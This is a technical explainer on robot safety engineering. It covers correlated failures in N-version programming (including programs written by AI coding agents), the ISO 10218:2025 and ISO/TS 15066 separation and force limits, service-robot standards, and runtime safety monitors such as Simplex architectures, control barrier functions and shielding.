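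How a robot should respond to a fault depends on whether it has a safe state to enter. A fail-safe system enters that state, while a fail-operational system continues its function. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two examples of fail-safe software. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. This was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it.

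Like the railway, the box carrier can nearly always respond to a fault by stopping. A two-legged robot needs its balance controller to keep working after a fault, so a redundant pair that only detects disagreement is not enough.

### Why two copies of a program fail together

Redundancy works well against wear because two contactors seldom wear out in the same week, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day. If the braking routine mishandles a worker standing exactly on the boundary of the scanner's field, two copies given the same reading will make the same error at the same instant. For such faults, β is close to 100%.

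N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write the program from the same specification. All the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority result. Its proponents expected separate teams to make different mistakes. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million.

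Knight and Leveson tested that expectation with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile defence system that processed radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. The experimenters then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared all 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

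The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

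Many of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but with rounded numbers it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes in the same parts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to clean up.

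### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the result for years. They argued that the programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited a UCLA study in which teams wrote six versions in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

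*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the experiment's programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any published for a UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson deliberately left methods out of their specification, whereas the UCLA study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which narrowed the programmers' choices. They also noted that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input.

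The strongest evidence on their side came from *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. It also found that the failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the study.

One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is fair for an aircraft in flight, but a robot that can stand still may treat disagreement as a reason to stop. Stopping on disagreement does not solve the problem when N-version programming is used for a protective stop, because that function has only two possible answers, stop or carry on, so two versions that are both wrong always agree.

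Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence did not hold for this one small problem, and that predictions relying on it may be too optimistic. They did not conclude that using several versions is useless. In their experiment, single programs failed on an average of 700 per million inputs, while majority votes of three failed on an average of 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the votes would have failed on about one input per million. Voting therefore greatly reduced failures, but they were still nearly 40 times as frequent as the independence assumption predicted.

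Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant software versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. In civil aviation the usual target is at most one failure in a billion hours, and testing one machine for that long would take about 114,000 years.

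### What diversity can still achieve

For decades, cost confined N-version programming to a few industries, but AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using the original specification. They generated 69 programs with different models, agents and programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form a long, thin triangle.

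Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Most of the gain comes from avoiding such extreme failure counts. More than half of the single programs had no failures, so a developer who could identify a good one would gain little from voting.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among three versions achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme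 inputs, such as the largest permitted values, and a safety function has to handle such unusual cases. Models newer than those in either study make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are not necessarily independent.

Diversity can achieve more if the channels differ in what they measure as well as in who wrote the code. Two programs that read the same scanner share its blind spots. It would be better for the box carrier to have a scanner in one channel and a pressure-sensitive bumper or a radar in the other, since a bumper still works when a surface reflects laser light badly. A bumper detects a person only on contact, though, so it would not replace the scanner at full speed. Knight and Leveson recommend something similar, noting that hardware designers search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them rather than leaving diversity to chance.

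ISO 13849-1 gives some credit for such differences. According to DGUV, software for diverse channels in categories 3 and 4 may meet requirements one level lower than the whole function would need. The experiments suggest that this credit should depend on a search for shared faults, and that having two different authors is not enough. The standard's 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so it gives manufacturers little guidance on counting a learned policy as one of the channels.

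### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

Designers also need to know which level each safety function has to reach. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, generally required performance level (PL) d with category 3, whatever the function and however small the robot. The 2025 edition largely drops this rule. Nelson Shea, who led the working group behind the standard, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the old edition required only a few safety functions from robot manufacturers, while the new one requires more than 20.

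Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool and the workpiece. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), written by a member of the standards committee, lists examples of the default levels in Part 2:

| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c |
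| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d |
| Enabling function, such as a switch that an operator must hold | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below a set limit of no more than 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The lower level for the emergency stop makes sense because that stop is a backup. Somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button, whereas the protective stop is supposed to work when nobody has noticed the danger. A designer may depart from a default but must carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. The new edition also requires a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example, which should not release the load. It is partly meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

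Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. ANSI's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, confirms the division and mentions a test for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot. IDEC, a maker of safety components, lists the criteria as mass, force and speed. ELE Times, an electronics magazine, gives the Class I limits as less than 10 kilograms, 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second. According to IBF Solutions, Class I robots usually need only PL b, because they are too weak to pose a significant hazard. All other robots are Class II.

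The class describes the bare robot, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. A weak arm holding a blade can still cut someone, so the application's designer has to assess the tool under Part 2.

Without category 3 as a general rule, one channel might be enough. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product specialists at an automation company, describes an alternative to two channels in the draft standard, which was to show a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The single channel in the calculation above, at 10⁻⁶, has more than twice this rate. It would pass if its checks found 96% of its dangerous failures instead of 90%, but a single undetected fault could still disable the stop, which category 3 rules out.

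The new edition also covers robots whose base moves. Nelson Shea notes that manufacturers must now explain how the arm's speed limit can apply when an additional axis, such as a rail, carries the whole arm. For example, if the box carrier's arm reaches forward at 250 millimetres per second while its base rolls at 1.5 metres per second, the gripper approaches a worker at 1.75 metres per second, seven times the reduced-speed limit.

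## How does a robot limit harm to a person close to it?

Even a stop that never fails can begin too late, and a robot without a fence will eventually touch someone. Engineers can keep a moving robot far enough from people that it always stops in time, or make its contact mild enough to do no serious harm. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, described four ways for people to share a space with an industrial robot. Its content is now in ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot applications.

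### Four ways to share a space

| Method | What the safety system measures | What triggers intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | Whether anyone is in the shared space, and whether the joints are still | A person enters, so the robot stops; a joint then moves, so the drives lose power |
| Hand guiding | Whether the operator is holding an enabling switch, and how fast the arm moves | The operator lets go of the switch, or the arm exceeds its speed limit |
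| Speed and separation monitoring | The distance between person and robot, and often their speeds | The distance shrinks to a calculated minimum |
| Power and force limiting | The force of a contact, often estimated from joint torque or motor current | The force exceeds a set limit |

A monitored stop would suit the box carrier at a workbench. The arm stands still with its motors powered while a worker puts parts into the box, and resumes once the worker steps back. IBF Solutions lists only the other three methods as types of collaboration in the new edition of ISO 10218-2. That is reasonable, since any well-guarded machine also stands still whenever someone is near.

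In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm by a handle while the motors carry the load. The other two methods let the robot keep working on its own near people, so they rely on numerical limits for distance, speed and force.

### How far away is far enough?

The minimum distance in speed and separation monitoring is called the protective separation distance. As Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 is:

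Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
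| Sₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is about 1.19 metres away. The person's walking accounts for more than half of that distance. The specification assumes that people move at 1.6 metres per second when the system does not measure their speed.

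Slow sensing increases the separation the robot must keep, because the person and the robot both keep moving until the robot reacts. In this example, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres.

| Reaction time | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.19 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.45 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.71 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.23 m |

A camera system that takes half a second to detect a person needs almost twice as much distance between the robot and the person as a scanner that takes a tenth of a second.

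At 1.5 metres per second, the box carrier's base stops within the 1.3 metres calculated earlier, but the formula gives a protective separation distance of 4.1 metres. The base takes a second and a half to brake, and the worker can walk 2.4 metres in that time. The worker who stepped out two metres ahead was safe only because they stood still. If the worker had walked towards the robot, the two would have met after about 0.7 seconds, with the base still moving at 0.9 metres per second. Protective fields on driverless trucks usually cover only the truck's stopping distance, so the protection depends on people not walking into a braking truck.

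Driving more slowly works better than braking harder, which would shorten the distance but might tip bolts out of the box. At half a metre per second, the distance falls to 1.4 metres, so it makes sense for the carrier to slow down near the ends of racks.

### Distances that change with the situation

A designer can put worst-case values into the formula to get one fixed distance, or let the system recalculate the distance from measured speeds. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the general standard for positioning safeguards, added calculations for separation distances that change as people and machines move, according to the Canadian website Drives and Controls.

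Adapting safety limits to the situation can make a robot more productive. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) notes that factories typically run a robot that works near people at one constant speed, set by the worst collision possible at that workplace. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a sorting task in which safety zones that grew and shrank with the speeds of the robot and operator cut working time by 10%.

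Robots slow down for passing delivery vehicles because existing sensors treat them as people. One proposed remedy is to let vehicles come closer than people before the robot slows, using thermal cameras to tell them apart. In the reported measurements, the cameras detected an operator up to four metres away, but clothing, helmets and masks hide body heat. A pressure-sensitive floor could not tell people from vehicles by weight alone, because a loaded worker can put 60 kilograms on one foot and a light vehicle only 50 on one wheel. Mistaking a person for a vehicle would remove most of the protection, while the opposite error only delays the robot by a few seconds. The classifier would therefore become part of the safety function and need the same performance level.

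Protection also depends on where the sensors sit. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe monitoring by observer systems outside the robot, such as a ceiling camera. The box carrier has to take its sensors with it, and they can't see behind the next rack. Sensors on the arm may have a very short range. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a capacitive skin from Bosch that detects obstacles only at two to five centimetres. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers five centimetres in a twentieth of a second, which is half the reaction time in the example above.

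Engineers can test the result on the real machine. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, measures the distance left between robot and obstacle after a full stop. That distance must still cover the person's approach, the reach into the sensor's field and the sensor's error. If the obstacle is a stationary post, the arm in the protocol's example must stop at least 0.94 metres from it, assuming that all of the position error comes from the sensor.

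### Clamping and pushing

Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a person but limits how hard the contact can be. According to IBF Solutions, this method has become much more important in recent years because it usually allows a robot to work without a fence.

How hard a robot may press on or hit a person depends on whether the person can move away. If the gripper clamps a hand against a workbench, the contact is called quasi-static, and stopping the robot is not enough to free the hand. If the arm bumps a worker's shoulder and the worker sways back, the contact is transient. A transient contact may be up to twice as hard as a quasi-static one, but only for half a second, after which the quasi-static limit applies.

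Each body region has a limit for force and a limit for pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. The force limit usually decides the matter for a broad, padded surface, such as the arm's housing, and the pressure limit for an edge or a corner. These are some of the values in ISO/TS 15066:

| Body region | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped | Force in a free push |
|---|---|---|---|
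| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | None permitted |
| Chest (pressure at the breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N |
| Hand (pressure on the back of the hand) | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 250 N/cm² | 440 N |
| Shin | 130 N | 220 N/cm² | 260 N |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of a 14-kilogram load resting on the hand. The specification gives no value for a free push against the face or skull, so designers have to keep the robot away from people's heads.

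### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits and the force limits rest on different evidence. For pressure, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a metal square 1.4 centimetres wide against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported that it had begun to hurt. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded pressures, so about three in four volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit.

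The force limits come from a review of 188 published sources and are meant to stay below the level that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise. A robot that stays within both limits may cause slight pain, but it should not injure anyone.

This evidence is reasonably good for factories but weak for other settings. The volunteers were healthy adults, and the test used one flat probe with rounded edges. It did not include children or elderly people with fragile skin.

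### From a force limit to a speed limit

A programmer sets speeds, so the force limits need converting. ISO/TS 15066 models the body region as a mass on a spring. The moving energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, which gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, m_H is the mass of that region, and m_R is the effective mass of the robot, which is the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

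For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram box has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, so μ is 10.9 kilograms. The highest speed for a free push is then 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second.

If the whole 200-kilogram box carrier rolls into the worker, μ rises to 33 kilograms and the permissible speed falls to about 0.31 metres per second. The base normally travels almost five times as fast, so force limiting can make contact with the arm tolerable at a workbench but cannot protect anyone in the aisle, where the carrier has to keep its distance from people.

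This rough model leaves out the shape of the surface that hits the person, and the pressure limit may require an even lower speed.

### Measuring contact on a real cell

Because of such simplifications, engineers also measure the contact. From the risk assessment, they list the places where the robot could hit or trap someone, such as a hand between the gripper and the bench. At each place they fix a measuring device that imitates the body part. It contains a force sensor behind a spring, whose stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand and 10 for a belly. A rubber layer stands in for skin and muscle, and a pressure-sensitive film on top records how the force spreads.

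The robot then runs its real program and hits the device at full speed, with the real gripper and load. The engineers compare the peak force in the first half second with the transient limits, and the force that remains afterwards with the clamping limits. If either value is too high, they can lower the speed, round off an edge, add padding or move the path away from the bench.

The measurement is valid only for the program and tool that the engineers tested. If someone later speeds up the arm, the old readings no longer apply.

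### A sharp tool on a gentle arm

Suppose an arm stops whenever it senses more than 50 newtons, well below every force limit in the table. If it presses on the back of a hand with 50 newtons through a rubber pad of two square centimetres, the pressure is 25 newtons per square centimetre. If it is holding a metal sheet and presses with the sheet's edge, two centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre thick, the same force produces 2,500 newtons per square centimetre. That is 13 times the limit for the hand, but the arm would not stop because the force is still within its threshold.

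A manufacturer's claim that an arm is "collaborative" is little evidence that a person can work safely beside it. The same box-carrying robot could be safe to touch when it carries foam pads and unsafe when it carries cut sheet metal, or an open box whose corner passes at face height. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot" because only the whole combination of arm, tool, load, program and workplace can be shown to be safe.

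### Robots among untrained people

All these numbers are based on workplaces with adults in them. In ZDNet Korea's *Agility Robotics: "Humanoids, Factories Before Homes"* (2026), the lead safety engineer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, argues that humanoids should enter homes last, because a home may contain a baby or a pet.

A child running at 3 metres per second raises the separation distance in the first example from 1.19 to 1.75 metres. A small child's head is also level with an adult's hands, the height at which a robot is likely to hold things, and the specification permits no free push to the head.

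The standard for such settings is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. ISO proposed revising it because the market was at an early stage in 2014, so the committee had paid too little attention to the hazards of each robot type. Some requirements had also proved unrealistic given the parts manufacturers could buy.

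ISO's 2024 public draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and professional service robots. It drops the clauses on carrying people, gives wearable robots a separate chapter, and adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that ride in lifts. It excludes toys, medical robots, robots faster than 20 kilometres an hour, and the cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover. The last exclusion is important because many of the robots people own are cleaning robots or lawn mowers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025.

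The draft also warns that anyone who uses the walking speeds in ISO 13855 must consider whether those speeds suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children.

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 its catalogue still listed the draft as awaiting approval, with the 2014 edition in force. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this is weak evidence that the new edition has been published.

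### Does the revised standard set any limits?

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) criticizes the update for lacking limits, test methods and enforcement mechanisms that might address the complexities of people and robots working together. The criticism appears in the introduction to an interview with Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.

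This judgment would be wrong if applied to the whole standard. The 2024 draft has a clause on verification and validation that covers most hazards, including wrong autonomous decisions and people failing to notice the robot. A mandatory annex specifies how well each safety function must perform, and another gives an example of how to test braking distance.

Lee argues that the standard acknowledges hazards that arise when a robot and a person react to each other's movements, but sets no binding criteria for when a robot has handled them well enough. For example, a robot and an old man who meet in a corridor might both move aside to the same side, then keep correcting until the man loses his balance, even though the robot never touches him or exceeds a speed limit.

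*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a review from the universities of Twente and Leiden, found that standards such as ISO/TS 15066 concentrate on collisions and seldom consider fear, fatigue or inattention in people working beside factory robots. Unease is harder to address because no instrument measures it as simply as a force sensor measures a push.

Lee also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and notes that the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users. This seems the most practical of the objections, because the separation formula already uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which was chosen with workers in mind.

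The complaint about enforcement applies to every ISO standard, since all of them are voluntary. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that manufacturers comply in practice when customers or regulators demand certification. European law also gives manufacturers a reason to comply. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission published the references of the new ISO 10218 in the EU's Official Journal, according to IBF Solutions, so a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes annexes that prepare it for the same status.

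## How does a runtime monitor override a controller nobody can verify?

A separation distance protects a worker only if the runtime monitor enforces it when the main controller issues a wrong command. The monitor has to work whatever is inside the main controller, which may be a neural network or a planner with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Training alone provides no guarantee. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of each way of learning a controller, and its entry is "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error without equations for the robot's motion.

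### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 as a safe way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*). The main controller does the robot's work. A fallback controller does something simple, such as braking, and is small enough to verify. Switching logic monitors the robot's state and passes on the command from one of the two controllers.

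On the box carrier, a learned policy might drive the base, while a separate short routine can slow the wheels evenly to a stop with the gripper closed. The policy may run for hours, and the routine takes over for a second or two when a worker steps out in front of the robot.

Engineers then have to prove properties only of the braking routine and the switching logic. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the main controller changes. That is a large advantage for a policy that its manufacturer retrains every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to have some confidence in the main controller, because they see the monitor as adding to that confidence, not replacing it.

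The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system, installed on these jets less than two years earlier, calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without any information about why the aircraft was diving.

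### Why the monitor has to test the next state

The earlier examples assumed gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared. Suppose that the bolts now lie low in the box, so the carrier can brake at 2 metres per second squared without spilling them, and that 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes take effect. At 1.5 metres per second the base needs

1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 metres

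to stop. With a delay of 0.3 seconds it needs 1.01 metres.

A monitor that checks only whether the robot could stop from its present position can intervene too late. Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the worker is standing 0.75 metres ahead. The carrier could still stop, so the monitor passes on the policy's command to keep rolling. By the next check the worker is 0.60 metres away, but the carrier needs 0.71 metres to stop, and it hits the worker at about 0.7 metres per second.

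The monitor must therefore test the state that a command would lead to. In the algorithm Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor calculates the state the robot will be in one step later if it obeys the main controller. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. At 0.75 metres, the predicted distance is 0.60 metres, so the monitor rejects the command, and the carrier stops 4 centimetres short of the worker.

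The proof that this always works does not depend on the quality of the main controller. The robot starts in the safe set. Every command that passes the test leads to another state in the set, and the designers chose the set so that the fallback controller never takes the robot out of it. The robot is therefore still in the safe set after every step.

These figures assume the worker is standing still. If the worker may walk towards the carrier at 1.6 metres per second, the boundary of the safe set moves out to about 2.1 metres, before allowing for sensor error.

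### Giving control back

The switching logic also has to return control to the main controller eventually. If it does so as soon as the robot is back in the safe set, a policy that keeps driving towards the worker will trigger the brakes again a moment later. The commands then alternate between driving and full braking, which engineers call chatter. Chatter wears out the motors, and on the box carrier it would shake bolts out of the box.

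One remedy is to return control only once the system is well inside the safe set. Nesti and colleagues did this on a small pendulum that a motor balances upright. Their instability index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which their fallback controller is guaranteed to recover. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index drops below 0.1. Another remedy is to continue the intervention until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's confirmation. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground.

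### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter can avoid chatter by changing the command gradually as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the carrier driving straight at a stationary worker, a suitable formula is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the worker, v the speed and a the strongest braking available. Here h is the distance that would be left over if the carrier braked fully now. (A real design would also subtract the distance covered during the delay.)

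The filter limits how fast this margin, h, may shrink. It requires the rate of change of h to be at least −γh, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

To turn the rule into a limit on the command, let u be the acceleration that the main controller requests, negative for braking. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/(2a) changes at the rate vu/a. The rule becomes

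−v − vu/a ≥ −γh

and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the worker is 1 metre away and the carrier is moving at 1.5 metres per second. The margin h is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 metres. With γ = 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.44 metres per second, but without braking it would shrink by 1.5 metres per second. The formula gives u ≤ 2 × (0.44/1.5 − 1), or about −1.4, so the carrier has to brake at about 1.4 metres per second squared or harder. With γ = 4, the margin may shrink by 1.75 metres per second, so the filter would let the carrier accelerate at up to 0.33 metres per second squared.

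The table gives the braking, in metres per second squared, that each filter requires at a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The last column is for an ideal switching monitor with no delay.

| Distance to the worker | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.08 | None | None |
| 1.5 m | 0.75 | None | None |
| 1.0 m | 1.42 | None | None |
| 0.8 m | 1.68 | 0.73 | None |
| 0.6 m | 1.95 | 1.80 | None |
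| 0.56 m | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three filters protect the same safe set but differ in permissiveness. With γ = 1 the carrier starts braking about 2.1 metres from the worker, and with γ = 4 at about 0.9 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation that uses such filters, likewise notes that how often a filter intervenes depends on both its parameters and the size of its safe set. In an aisle where workers come and go all day, γ = 1 would make the carrier slow, while γ = 4 would make it brake more sharply.

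The designer can't raise γ at will, because the filter acts only once per control cycle. Hsu and colleagues show that γ must stay below 1 divided by the cycle time, or the rule would allow the margin to fall below zero before the next check. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds the limit is 10, so γ = 4 is acceptable. With a cycle of 0.3 seconds the limit is 3.3, and γ = 4 no longer protects the worker. This bound ignores changes in the rate within a cycle, so practical filters keep some extra margin.

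When the robot has one command, the filter takes the smaller of the requested acceleration and the limit. When it has several, such as a speed for each wheel and joint, the filter looks for the set of commands that satisfies the rule and is as close as possible to the requested set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that for many robots this is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve within a control cycle.

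The braking term in h is essential. If h were just d, the margin would shrink at the rate v whatever the requested acceleration, because acceleration changes the speed but doesn't instantly change the distance. The rule would then not depend on the command, so the filter couldn't enforce it by adjusting the command.

### Finding the safe set

The formula for h was easy to find because the carrier was driving in a straight line towards one obstacle. Once the base can steer, the arm can swing and other workers are nearby, there is no general recipe for such a formula, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Other methods can find the safe set, and they differ in how much they calculate in advance and how much while the robot is moving.

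| Method | Calculation before deployment | Calculation in each control cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | An engineer finds a formula and proves that it works | A small optimisation |
| Reachability analysis | A value for every point of a grid of states | Looking up the value |
| Shielding | A fallback controller and a small set of final states, such as standstill | One simulation of the fallback |
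| Predictive filter | A small set of final states and a bound on errors | An optimisation over a whole plan |

Reachability analysis calculates the largest safe set there is. It assigns to each state x a value V(x), the smallest distance from an accident that the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on. The value obeys the equation

V(x) = min { l(x), max V(f(x, u)) }

where l(x) is the present distance from an accident, f(x, u) is the next state after command u, and the maximum runs over all commands. The computer starts with V = l at every grid point and applies the equation again and again until the values stop changing. States with a value of zero or more form the safe set. If the carrier is half a metre from the worker at 1.5 metres per second, l is 0.5, which looks harmless. But even full braking leads to a collision, and the value settles at −0.06 metres, the same as h.

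The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values per variable, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points. A vehicle with two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate needs 10 billion. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸, more than any computer can store. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

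Neural networks can approximate the values for larger systems. Wang and colleagues trained a related network, a barrier function for a simulated car on a race track, in one hour. But a learned safe set is another component that the engineer has to verify.

Reachability analysis can also treat the unpredictable part of the world as an opponent who always makes the worst possible move. This gives a strong guarantee, but it is harder to apply when the opponent is a person. A worker can always walk up to a stopped robot, so if every contact counted as an accident, a robot that can't outrun people would have no safe states. Designers can avoid this by counting only contact with a moving robot. Even then, worst-case assumptions about people can make a robot so cautious that it hardly moves, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

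Model predictive shielding checks each command by simulation, without a map of the safe set. In each cycle it simulates the robot following the main controller for one step and then switching to the fallback controller. If the simulation ends in a small set of clearly safe states, such as standing still on clear floor, the command goes through. For the carrier, this means simulating one stop, which takes almost no computation.

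A shield can be only as permissive as its fallback allows. If the carrier's fallback can brake but not steer, the shield will reject a command from which the carrier could easily have swerved around the worker. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, compares three fallback-based methods by the states in which each does not override the main controller.

Shielding can also deal with floor that the scanner can't see. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for a mobile robot that treats only observed free space as free, and rejects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within that space. If a rack hides everything beyond half a metre of the carrier's path, this filter limits the carrier to about 1.2 metres per second. The guarantee holds only if the surroundings don't move, so it covers a parked trolley behind the rack but not a worker who walks out from there.

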